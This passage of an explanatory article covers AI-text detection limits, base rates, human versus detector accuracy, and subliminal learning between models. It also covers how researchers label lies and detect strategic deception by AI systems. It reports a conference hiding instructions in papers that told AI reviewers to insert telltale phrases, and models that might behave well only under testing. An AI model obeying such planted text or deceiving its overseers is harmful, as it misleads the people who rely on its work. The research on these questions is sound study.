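| TV | Highest possible accuracy, equal classes | Highest possible AUROC | Highest true positive rate with 1% false positives |
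|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column is the most discouraging for schools. Even when the two sources overlap by only 10%, a detector that wrongly accuses one in a hundred honest students can miss 9% of machine-written essays.

The best detector may also have a lower AUROC than the table gives. In the example with four kinds of essay, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.92, but the best possible ranking reaches only 0.845. Sadasivan and colleagues show that for any distribution of human text, there is some distribution of machine text for which the best detector reaches the bound, so nobody can lower the bound without knowing more about the texts.

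The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the TV between men's and women's retinal photographs from a network's AUROC. A network can only reach an AUROC of 0.97 for sex if the TV is at least about 0.76. The best achievable accuracy, for equal numbers of men and women, is then at least about 88%. The photographs contained all of that information even when ophthalmologists could only guess the sex.

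Sadasivan and colleagues expect the TV for text to shrink as language models get better at imitating people, but their evidence is suggestive and weak. They sorted the vocabulary of GPT-2, a model from 2019, into five groups and compared the sequences of groups in its output with those in human text. The output of larger versions of GPT-2 was closer to the human text. But replacing words with group names discards most of the information, so the true distances must be at least as large as these estimates and could be much larger. Another reason for doubt is that the annotators who often write with language models had a true positive rate 89 points above their false positive rate. For the articles they read, the TV was therefore at least about 0.89, allowing for some sampling error.

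Developers can also increase the distance on purpose with a watermark. In one common scheme, a secret rule uses each word to divide the possible next words into a "green" and a "red" list, and the model favours green ones. Readers don't notice, but a program that knows the rule can count the green words. Sadasivan and colleagues cite a test in which such a program recognised 99.8% of watermarked texts with a false positive rate of 1%. Every label is correct because the developer put the watermark there. However, the program detects only text from models that add the watermark.

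### More evidence from the same source

Detection may still be possible when the TV for a single text is 0.1. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) replied that a detector often has many texts from one source, such as a Twitter account run by either a person or a program.

Suppose a certain turn of phrase appears in 55% of a program's posts and 45% of a person's, and nothing else differs. The TV for one post is 0.1, and the best guess from one post is right 55% of the time. With several posts, the best rule is to guess the program if most of them contain the phrase. This works like Condorcet's majority votes, with posts in place of judges, so accuracy is 63% with 11 posts, 84% with 101 and 95% with about 270.

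In general, if the texts are independent, the TV between the two possible *collections* of texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the number of texts needed to reach a given AUROC grows roughly as

1/TV² × log(1/(1 − AUROC))

If the phrase appeared in 50.5% of posts from one source and 49.5% from the other, the TV would be 0.01, a tenth as large, and the detector would need about a hundred times as many posts, or 27,000. Sometimes far fewer are enough. For example, if one in a hundred of a program's posts contained something no person would write, the TV would also be 0.01, but about 300 posts would probably include at least one of these.

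In their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose, as the theory predicts it should, when it received two passages from the same source instead of one. The increase was from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, adding the two passages' scores would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81. The rest of the gain may come from how the researchers built the pairs, since pairing also creates many more training examples.

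The two theorems are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues assume two fixed, known distributions and ask what a detector can do with one text. Chakraborty and colleagues assume the same two distributions but give the detector many independent texts that all come from one of them. They use the same formula for the AUROC, with the TV for the whole collection in place of the TV for one text. Their claim that detection is possible requires only that the TV for one text isn't exactly zero. The two groups disagree about whether it is more common to have one text, like a teacher with an anonymous essay, or many, like a company investigating an account with thousands of posts.

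The assumption most likely to fail is that the samples are independent. Sentences in one essay share a topic and an author's habits, so the twentieth adds less information than the first, and a second copy of the essay would add none. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent texts and find that a detector needs more of them.

The texts may also come from more than one source, as when a person writes some of an account's posts and leaves the rest to a program. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) analyses machine text with a human-like share *α* mixed in. In its proof, the mixture reduces the distance between human and machine text from TV to (1 − *α*) × TV, so a detector needs 1/(1 − *α*)² times as much text, or four times as much if half of the material is human-like.

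### Many human writers

Both theorems treat human writing as a single distribution. Garland points out that a teacher has many students who write differently, and usually doesn't know how a suspected student normally writes. Suppose the TV between one student's writing and the machine's is only 0.05, and the school requires a false positive rate of at most 1% for every student. The detector can then flag at most 1% + 5% = 6% of machine-written essays, even if the other students' work is easy to tell apart from the machine's.

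If the school insists on catching cheats instead, it will falsely accuse many of the same students. In Garland's example, 10% of students write within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the machine. A detector that catches 80% of machine-written essays must falsely flag at least 75% of these students' own essays, and so at least 7.5% of all honest essays. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. We can't infer them from the high error rates of existing detectors, because those detectors may be far from the best possible.

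A student's earlier essays would help, because the teacher could compare the new essay with them instead of with everyone's writing. As with the edit history, the improvement would come from new information, not from a better program.

### Subliminal learning

Differences that are invisible in single examples can still have large effects when a model learns from thousands of them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave the name "subliminal learning" to a case in which one language model picks up another's preferences from apparently unrelated data. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment:

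1. Instruct a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as pandas.
2. Have it continue sequences of random numbers 30,000 times.
3. Discard replies that contain anything except correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train a copy of the original model, the student, on these numbers.
5. Train another copy on numbers from a model without the instruction, as a control.
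6. Ask both copies to name their favourite animal.

Many students named their teacher's favourite much more often than the control did. The favourites also included actors and politicians. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, the control named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of replies, while the student of a teacher told to love him named him in about 78%.

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a trait-bearing teacher's number sequences from control sequences. Its AUROC was 0.53, and they concluded that the two sets are not meaningfully separable. But if the numbers contained no trace of the teacher's preference, students could differ from controls only by chance.

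The sample-size argument can explain both results. The classifier judged one sequence at a time, while the student learned from 10,000 sequences by the same teacher. If the classifier's AUROC of 0.53 is not due to chance, and its scores are normally distributed, adding up its scores over 100 sequences would give an AUROC of about 0.77, and over 1,000 sequences about 0.99. The classifier could then identify the source of the whole dataset.

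Part of the trace may be just a shift in how often certain numbers appear. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's replies. They then replaced every number in an unbiased model's replies with a random draw that followed these frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in the order. In small models called Pythia-160M, students still acquired 40–92% of the original effect. In the larger OLMo-1B models, they acquired only 5–36%, so most of the trace there was not in these frequencies. A person with a spreadsheet could also count number frequencies, given enough replies and a control set to compare them with. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, describe such shifts as difficult for people to discern, but they say this as background, not as the result of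 a test on people.

A student's new preference is also an imprecise guide to its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong measured how much training raised the probability of each possible answer, and in 75.3% of 900 evaluations another answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could make its student favour green.

The effect is real but does not appear reliably. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in one of their three models, and some Qwen students became *less* likely to name their teacher's animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. In its experiments, the effect disappeared when the researchers retrained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation.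 One student named wolves in 50% of replies when tested with the opening instruction from its training, but in only 13% without it. However, Tang and colleagues observed the effect after retraining all the weights of Pythia-160M. The two groups used different models, so LoRA may be necessary only in some models.

### Why an excellent detector can be wrong half the time

At a school where only 1% of essays are machine-written, most accusations by the annotators who often write with language models would be wrong. Even if a detector had a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, half the essays it flagged would be human-written. Among 10,000 essays, it would flag 99 of the 100 machine-written ones and 99 of the 9,900 human-written ones. Such a detector is possible only if the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is at least 0.98, which means that the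 two hardly overlap.

The share of examples that have the property is the base rate. If it is *b*, the true positive rate *t* and the false positive rate *f*, then the share of alarms that are correct is

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

| Machine-written essays | Correct alarms per 10,000 essays | False alarms per 10,000 essays | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
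| 10% | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

When 1% of essays are machine-written, the detector is 99% accurate, the same as a teacher who never accuses anyone. A weaker detector is less accurate than that teacher. In the example with four kinds of essay, the most suspicious kind is five times as common among machine essays as among human ones. At the same 1% base rate, an essay of this kind still has less than a 5% chance of being machine-written, so never flagging anything produces the fewest mistakes.

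The base rate also matters for programs that report a percentage. In Schnell's example, an instructor sees "98% AI-generated." The number might be the share of sentences that look machine-made, or a score rescaled to run from 0 to 100. It can be the probability that a machine wrote the essay only if the program's calculation includes a base rate. If that rate were set at 50%, the reported probability would be far too high in a class where few students cheat.

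A second source of evidence helps a great deal. If the school checks the 198 flagged essays with another method that has the same error rates but makes independent mistakes, both methods will flag about 98 machine-written essays and one human-written essay. Rerunning the first detector on the same essays would normally repeat its mistakes.

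## Do detectors beat people at recognising AI-made text and images?

Researchers who generate AI-made texts themselves can give the same texts to people and to programs and score both against each text's known source. This was not possible in the test with admissions officers, because the essays' "true" labels came from a detector.

### Nine readers and 300 articles

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer took 150 nonfiction articles from eight American publications, including *National Geographic* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They gave a language model each article's title, subtitle and approximate length and had it write a counterpart. The articles in a pair had the same topic and roughly the same length, so annotators could not use topic to tell which articles were machine-written. The annotators read the 300 articles in five batches of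 60, in random order and without titles, and didn't know that the articles came in pairs.

The machine-written half of the articles came from GPT-4o in the first batch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the second, and o1-pro, a more advanced OpenAI model, in the fourth. The third batch used GPT-4o again and the fifth used o1-pro again, but the researchers disguised the machine-written articles in both to make them harder to recognise.

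All nine annotators read the first batch. The four who didn't write with language models did little better than guessing on it, yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users. One of the four used language models every day, but not for writing, so familiarity with chatbots doesn't seem to be enough to recognise AI-made text.

The five frequent users were the best of eleven people with a suitable background, not a random sample of frequent users. The study began with five annotators of varied experience, and only one, who edited AI-generated text daily, did well. Russell and colleagues then recruited ten more people who often used language models and had worked as editors or writers. Each judged five articles that most of the original annotators had got wrong. Five people got at least four right and went on to judge the rest of the batch.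 Four of them reached the required 54 correct verdicts out of 60 and joined the original annotator who had done well.

This selection inflates the results for the first batch, because anyone who scored below 90% on it was excluded. But the other four batches came after the selection, so those 240 articles are a fair test of the people who remained. The table covers all 300 articles.

| Judge | Machine-written articles missed (of 150) | Human-written articles flagged (of 150) | Total mistakes | Missed in the fifth batch (of 30) |
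|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five frequent users | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Annotator 5 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Annotator 4 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| Annotator 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 3 |
| Annotator 2 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 4 |
| Annotator 3 | 61 | 3 | 64 | 30 |
| Pangram, in its mode for disguised text | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Pangram, in its standard mode | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| GPTZero | 24 | 1 | 25 | 16 |
| Binoculars | 50 | 2 | 52 | 28 |
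| RADAR | 127 | 3 | 130 | 30 |

Pangram and GPTZero are commercial detectors, and Binoculars and RADAR are open-source ones.

Skill at spotting AI-written text can be narrow. Annotator 3 made only six mistakes on the first batch and two on the second and third together, but missed 25 of o1-pro's 30 articles and all 30 of the disguised ones. The annotator's explanations show that these misses came from treating contractions and slang, which o1-pro used often, as signs of a human writer.

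The majority vote was far more accurate than any of the five people because they relied on different clues. One looked at whether the quotations sounded natural, another at how the article flowed. About two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude mentioned an Emily or a Sarah, but only one person noticed the names. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been wrong about one or two of the 300 articles, and it was wrong about one. Condorcet's assumption of independence seems to hold fairly well here, perhaps because these people had learned to recognise AI text separately and had never received feedback from the researchers.

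The combined vote of five people made one mistake and Pangram made five, but the difference could be luck. If no article fooled both, the six mistakes would split at least this unevenly between equally good judges more than one time in five. Pangram made fewer mistakes than each of the five people did individually, though its lead over the best of them could also be luck. The vote was also expensive, at about $14 per article.

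Russell and colleagues also compiled the annotators' clues into a guide and gave it to GPT-4o. In its best configuration, GPT-4o flagged 78% of the machine-written articles and 11% of the human-written ones, but it flagged only one of the 30 machine-written articles in the fifth batch. The guide evidently conveyed only part of the annotators' skill.

The labels are very good but not perfect. The human-written articles appeared between October 2022 and December 2024, so journalists could have used a chatbot for some of them. The vote flagged none of the 150, so they probably contained little AI text.

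### Larger groups of ordinary readers

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude in *Can Humans Tell?* that people cannot reliably tell machine-written news from human-written news. They collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, who rated fragments of news on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The ratings of human and machine fragments did not differ significantly, and none of the six language models was easier to recognise than the others.

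This agrees with the results for the annotators who don't write with language models, but it is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests. About 98% of the fragments came from machines, so if people saw the two kinds in those proportions, only about 46 judgments were of human writing. With so few, the estimated AUROC has a margin of error of about ±0.08, and the study could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the two kinds apart. The paper's counts also conflict, because the total implies about two judgments per person but the paper reports that everyone judged at least five fragments.

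Loth and colleagues found that people who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35), and suggest that analytical skill can be learned. But nearly every fragment was machine-written, so anyone who tended to answer "machine" would be accurate, and these participants may just have been more suspicious. The models are also old (the newest was GPT-4o), and three were small open models, so the study is weak evidence about current models or about readers who have seen much more AI text since.

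People may also recognise AI text better when they are looking for it. In one study that Ramos reviewed, 21 women held written conversations with a partner who might be a chatbot. Those who knew about this possibility identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't, though the groups were tiny. In a much bigger study in the same review, 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified whether a person or AI had written short narratives 66% of the time. Ordinary readers therefore perform at about chance in many experiments, but not in all of them.

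### Detectors tested without people

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on a wider range of writing. The open-source detector was based on a model called RoBERTa and trained on the output of GPT-2. The 1,992 human passages all dated from before 2020 and included news, blogs, reviews, CVs and excerpts from novels. Four AI models wrote a counterpart for each passage.

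For their main results, Jabarian and Imas chose the cutoff that worked best on these same passages for each detector and genre. This shows what a detector can achieve with ideal settings, but a school or publisher would need its own labelled examples to find such settings. They therefore also report results with a single cutoff for everything. The middle columns of the table give the range across language models and, for the tuned cutoffs, across genres as well.

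| Detector | Machine passages missed, tuned cutoffs | Machine passages missed, one cutoff of 0.5 | Human passages flagged, one cutoff of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–2% | 1–3% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 0–7% | 0.3–3% | 0.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0–4% | 3–37% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | 0.5–51% | 0.5–2% | 95% |

The choice of cutoff hardly matters for Pangram, but it takes Originality.ai from missing almost none of the passages by Claude Opus 4 to missing more than a third. Even with tuned cutoffs, RoBERTa flagged at least 31% of the human passages in every genre, too many to be useful with either method. It was trained on output from GPT-2, a much older model than the four in this test, and is now out of date.

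When the researchers ran the machine-written passages through a commercial program that disguises AI text, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most genres. Originality.ai missed up to 21%, while Pangram detected nearly all the longer passages.

The collection may be easier to classify than real submissions. Half of the human passages come from novels published before 2000, and some are so old-fashioned that they contain no full stops. A detector could distinguish them from a modern chatbot's prose largely by their dated style. The passages also come from well-known public datasets, which developers may have used to train the detectors.

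Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. It used passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three recent models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the AI passages, half from only a short, plain request and half by imitating one of the 99 authors.

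| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Plain AI passages missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Imitations missed (of 297) | 30 | 32 | 53 |
| Scientific imitations missed (of 99) | 25 | 24 | 29 |

All three detectors recognised nearly every plain passage but missed 10–18% of the imitations, mostly in scientific writing. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 imitations of scientists, but only one of 99 imitations of fiction writers. Scientists' style may be closer to a language model's, or models may show fewer of their recognisable habits when writing in this genre.

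Zero mistakes on 495 human-written passages is impressive, but it is still compatible with a false positive rate of about 0.6%. The uncertainty is larger than this figure suggests because each author contributed five passages, and a detector that classifies one correctly will probably classify the other four correctly too.

Other tests have gone less well for the detectors. Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) concluded that commercial detectors are "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". Results also varied widely between products in a small test by the Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers. The Guild ran five programs on ten of its own articles from 2020 to 2022, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. Pangram rated every article 0% AI, while a program called Sidekicker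 rated every one at least 71% AI.

### Images and voices

People seem to recognise AI-made voices more easily than AI-made pictures or text. Ramos calculated 34 estimates of human accuracy from 30 studies. The confidence interval was entirely above 50% for all three estimates on voices, three of the seven on images, and only two of the 24 on text. However, many of the text studies had 20 or fewer raters, which is too few to show that accuracy was above 50% unless it was far above.

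In one of the voice studies, 36 native Korean listeners judged 75.4% of recordings correctly. In one of the image studies, 104 adults recognised 63.7% of AI-made pictures overall, but 29% of those from a generator called FLUX.1-dev. Both image figures are true positive rates, so they don't show how often people mistook real pictures for AI-made ones. However, the same people judged pictures from all the generators, so a general reluctance to call pictures artificial would have lowered the rate for every generator, not just FLUX.1-dev. An average over several generators can therefore hide one whose pictures people usually accept as real.

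In a study of 250 adults, participants told AI-made faces from real ones with an average accuracy of 61%, and some were consistently better than others. In another study, 166 adults recognised AI-made faces less often than they would have by guessing, perhaps because these faces looked more typical than real ones.

Ramos's review is about human accuracy, so it cannot show whether a program would do better with the same pictures or recordings.

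### Which detectors beat which people

Pangram clearly beats readers who don't write with language models. In the first batch of Russell and colleagues' study, it judged all 60 articles correctly, while those readers were right about half the time. GPTZero also judged all 60 correctly. Over all 300 articles, GPTZero made fewer mistakes than two of the five frequent users of language models but more than the other three, mainly because it missed many of o1-pro's articles.

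No program in that study beat the frequent users' vote. But one of these five carefully selected users did worse than a free program, so the result doesn't show that frequent users, let alone people in general, are better than detectors. It also covers only American nonfiction of under 1,000 words from models available in early 2025. Developers have probably retrained the detectors since then, and annotators who learned the habits of one generation of models may not recognise the next, as Annotator 3's results suggest.

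Detectors are not always more accurate than ordinary readers. In a study of German academic writing that Ramos summarises, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. Detectors also recognised the AI texts only slightly better than chance, so the lecturers were about as good as the detectors, but this may be because the detectors were bad at German.

Neither the Jabarian and Imas test nor the Epoch AI test had human judges, so the detectors' near-perfect scores don't show that they beat skilled people. It would be especially useful to know whether frequent users can recognise the scientific imitations that the detectors missed. If they can, the text contains evidence that the detectors don't use. If they can't, the imitations may be so close to what a scientist would write that no detector can be accurate on them.

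### When a person and a machine share the writing

Every text in the tests with matched passages had one author, but many real texts have two. A student may write a draft and ask a chatbot to improve the grammar, or ask for an outline and write every sentence herself. Even a complete record of how she wrote the essay doesn't determine the label, because somebody first has to decide how much help makes an essay "machine-written".

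How lightly edited text is labelled can change a detector's measured accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) distinguishes labelling it as AI text from labelling it as human text with assistance, and warns against comparing the resulting rates as if they were ordinary errors. Suppose a school tests a detector on 100 essays by students, 100 by a chatbot, and 100 that students wrote and a chatbot polished, and the detector flags 1, 99 and 60 of them respectively. Its false positive rate is 1% if the polished essays count as AI text and 30.5% if they count as human text.

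| Label for the polished essays | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 159 of 200 (79.5%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Human-written | 99 of 100 (99%) | 61 of 200 (30.5%) |
| Left out of the test | 99 of 100 (99%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |

The detector's 300 verdicts are the same in every row, but its error rates change with the definition. Under one definition it misses a fifth of the students who cheated, and under another it wrongly flags almost a third of the honest students. A company could make its detector look more accurate by leaving out the polished essays.

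Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools which allow grammar correction should set a strict limit on false positives, so that the detector rarely flags lightly edited work. This may reduce such accusations, but a single score cannot separate a heavily polished human essay from a lightly disguised machine one. Some detectors now offer a third verdict, "Mixed". Epoch AI counted "Mixed" as a miss because none of its passages had two authors. If it had counted "Mixed" as a detection, Pangram would have missed 6% of the imitations instead of 10%.

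NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a test of four detectors on 160 academic papers, 40 of which combined human and AI text. Pangram detected AI use in 37 of these, and did equally well on 40 papers in which a person had rewritten AI text. This shows that a detector can often tell that a machine was involved, which is a different property from how much the machine contributed. According to Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, two researchers who estimated AI use in over a million journal articles acknowledged that their method had a limited ability to distinguish text that AI had polished from text it had written outright.

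何星辉 (He Xinghui, 2026), in *热点回应丨论文AI检测亟待划定边界*, a report for a Chinese science newspaper, writes that over 100 Chinese universities use detector scores when they review theses, and that most set the limit between 30% and 40%. Yuan Junpeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, explains in the report that the score is the probability that a machine wrote the text, although the limit sounds like a cap on the share a machine may write. Some experts in the report propose sorting theses into four classes: human, polished, AI-generated, and AI-generated but disguised. Testing a detector that does this would require labelled examples of all four classes, and someone would have to decide where polishing ends and generation begins.

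### What confirms a verdict when no record exists

Outside experiments, people mostly use detectors on texts of unknown origin. Nature's *AI-detection tools have made huge leaps forward* (August 2026) reported that scientists and publishers were testing a new generation of detectors. *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (Ruberry, 2026) says people have credited Pangram with helping to end a lucrative book deal and expose AI use at two major newspapers. If the writer denies using AI, the detector's record on other texts may be the only evidence.

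NPR interviewed Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter who lost a chance at a job after a client's detectors flagged her writing sample, though the client said other factors decided it. McGraw says she wrote every word. Running more detectors would not settle whether she did, since they may share the same weakness. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist, told NPR that many detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Text from a model's own training data is also predictable to it, so these detectors can mistake a well-known human text for a machine's.

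Detectors have mistaken old human-written texts for AI output. In late 2022, the science writer Janelle Shane tested a passage from her own 2019 book, and one detector labelled it machine-written with 98.7% confidence. According to He Xinghui, a detector also gave a probability of over 60% that AI had written a classic essay by Zhu Ziqing, who died in 1948. The dates prove both results wrong. For a text from 2026, a writer would need other evidence, such as drafts or an edit history.

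An organisation can estimate how common AI text is without knowing whether any particular verdict is right. The American Association for Cancer Research did this with Pangram for manuscripts submitted to its journals. Slashdot reports that the association found probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts from 2024. It also ran Pangram on submissions from 2021. ChatGPT didn't exist then, so the share flagged that year gives Pangram's false positive rate in this field. Subtracting that rate from the 2024 figure gives a fair estimate of the increase, as long as researchers' own style hasn't changed much since.

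Accusing an individual writer requires stronger evidence than estimating how much text is AI-made. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth criticises a preprint that used Pangram on 250,000 newspaper articles and concluded that 9% of American news contains AI text. Four of the preprint's authors worked for Pangram. If the program wrongly flags 0.5% of human-written articles, about 1,100 of its 22,500 flags would be false. Correcting for these would lower the overall figure only from 9% to about 8.5%, but roughly one in twenty accusations based on the flags would be wrong.

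An organisation can sometimes create a record of what was made by AI. One way is a watermark, but The Scientist's *Why Is It So Hard to Tell If a Piece of Text* points out that this only works if the companies that make the models cooperate. The International Conference on Machine Learning found a method that doesn't need their cooperation. It requires people who submit papers to review other submissions, and it bans them from using AI to do so. According to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*, the organisers hid text in the papers that instructed any AI to include certain telltale phrases in its review. They caught about 2% of the authors and rejected their papers.

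A planted phrase is much better evidence than a suspicious style, because a human reviewer would have almost no reason to write it. The trap probably missed other reviewers who used AI, so 2% is best read as a minimum. The reviews it caught are real-world examples of AI text whose origin is known, which are otherwise very hard to get. Running a detector on them would show how often it recognises AI text that people produced for their own purposes rather than for an experiment.

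## Can lies and deceptive intent be labelled?

A computer log can show that a program wrote an essay, but not what a speaker believed. On the usual definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so an annotator labelling one has to know what the speaker believed as well as what she said. To label an attempt to deceive, the annotator also has to know what the speaker was trying to achieve.

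### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 41 people each judged whether 16 strangers, who spoke for just under a minute, were lying. Average accuracy was about 54%. People recognised 48% of the lies and mistook 39% of the true statements for lies.

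With so much data, the average accuracy is certainly above chance, but only slightly. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%, but much of this spread comes from small samples. Allowing for that, Bond and DePaulo estimate that true accuracy varies between studies with a standard deviation of only 4.5 percentage points. People whose jobs involve detecting lies are also only slightly better than chance.

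Most of these studies used equal numbers of lies and true statements. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines that design. If only one statement in ten were a lie, people with the same error rates would be right 60% of the time, because they lean towards believing what they hear. But only about 12% of the statements they judged to be lies would actually be lies.

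Asking more people may not help much, because a majority vote corrects only the mistakes that judges don't share. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo found that verdicts depend more on the speaker than on the judge. People believed liars who seemed credible more often than truthful speakers who didn't. A majority would therefore tend to believe the same convincing liars that individual judges believe.

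*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compares two explanations for people's low accuracy. People may rely on the wrong cues, in which case a detector could do better with the same recordings, or liars and truthful speakers may behave so similarly that there is little to detect. Of the 158 behavioural cues that researchers have examined, most had no connection with lying and the rest were mostly weak, which favours the second explanation. But researchers examined only cues they had thought of measuring, and neural networks might find others, as they found differences between men's and women's retinas that ophthalmologists had never looked for.

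### Certain labels for small lies, uncertain labels for large ones

To train a detector of human lies, developers need recordings of lies. In a laboratory, they can ask some participants to lie and others to tell the truth. The labels are then nearly certain, but the lies matter little to the people telling them. In about 55% of the groups that Bond and DePaulo analysed, the speakers had no particular reason to want to succeed.

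Lies to the police or to a spouse matter more, but someone has to establish that they were lies, usually through a confession or other evidence. The confirmed lies may not be typical. Suppose suspects tell 200 clumsy lies and 200 skilful ones, and investigators later confirm 80 of the clumsy lies and 20 of the skilful ones. A detector that recognises 90% of clumsy lies and 20% of skilful ones will catch 76% of the confirmed lies but only 55% of all 400. Collecting more confirmed cases in the same way would make the 76% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 55%.

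The selection is worse if the detector influences who confesses. Interrogators may press suspects who failed a lie-detector test and let the others go. Most confessions will then come from liars who failed the test, while liars who passed are never recorded as liars.

A program trained on instructed lies might well beat 54% on more recordings from the same experiment, but that would not show that it could beat people in a courtroom. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers appear more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, and they suspect that this can happen even when the speakers are telling the truth. A program that had learned signs of strain from students could therefore flag an honest defendant as lying. To find out how it performs in court, its developers would need labelled courtroom lies, which are hard to get.

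### When is an AI system's false statement a lie?

Developers also want to detect deception by AI systems, because a system that behaves well only during safety tests could do harm afterwards. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack the labelled examples to show that such a detector works. They focus on strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. They count a model as having a belief to the extent that treating it as having one helps predict its behaviour.

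A false statement alone does not establish strategic deception, and neither does misleading behaviour in an animal. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably repeating a habit. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, would act differently if she believed something different about her opponent.

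One of their experiments shows how hard this is to settle for a language model. They gave Gemini, Google's model, a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's first message) describing it as Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then told users that it was Qwen. There are at least four ways to read this answer, and the most obvious is that it is a lie, because Gemini correctly says that it is Gemini without the prompt.

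Gemini's answer may be a conditioned response. Developers train models to follow system prompts, so Gemini may repeat whatever name the prompt contains. Smith and colleagues doubt this because users could easily get Gemini to give its real name when the prompt was changed to "Pretend you are Qwen", which is also an instruction.

Gemini may instead be playing a role. Smith and colleagues tested this by telling models, "You can stop roleplaying now," and asking who they were. The instruction almost always worked after openly fictional prompts, including "Pretend you are Qwen", but not after "You are Qwen".

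They prefer the explanation that the prompt changed what Gemini believes about itself. Gemini went back to giving its real name only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or after prompts that resembled attempts to break its safety training. All four models they tested also rated these system prompts as far more plausible than the fictional ones. If Gemini believes it is Qwen, its answer is an honest mistake, and a detector that labels it "honest" is right.

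Sticking to a story under questioning suggests that a model believes it, but a determined liar would do the same. Smith and colleagues concede that interrogation is unreliable when a model may be keeping up a lie. Researchers then have to infer what the model believes from its behaviour in other situations, but the prompt may have changed that belief.

Role play is more plausible in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a collection of test scenarios meant to measure a model's honesty separately from its accuracy. In one scenario, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who knows about a security problem, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it also described the agent's posture and racing pulse, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.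 MASK labels the reply dishonest, but the model may not have been trying to mislead anyone.

### Labelling falsehood instead of intent

Smith and colleagues assess five ways around these problems and conclude that none is sufficient alone. One is to ignore intent and label any statement that contradicts the model's beliefs. Such statements are much easier to produce than strategic deception, and researchers can exclude honest mistakes by checking the model's answers under neutral conditions.

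The organisers of Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition in July 2026, took this approach by asking a model the same question several times without pressure to lie. If its answers were consistent, they treated them as its belief and labelled a later contradictory answer a lie. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes one research group's entry, which reached an average AUROC of 0.945 with access to the model's internal workings and 0.926 without. Another team overtook it on the last day, with about 0.97 and 0.95.

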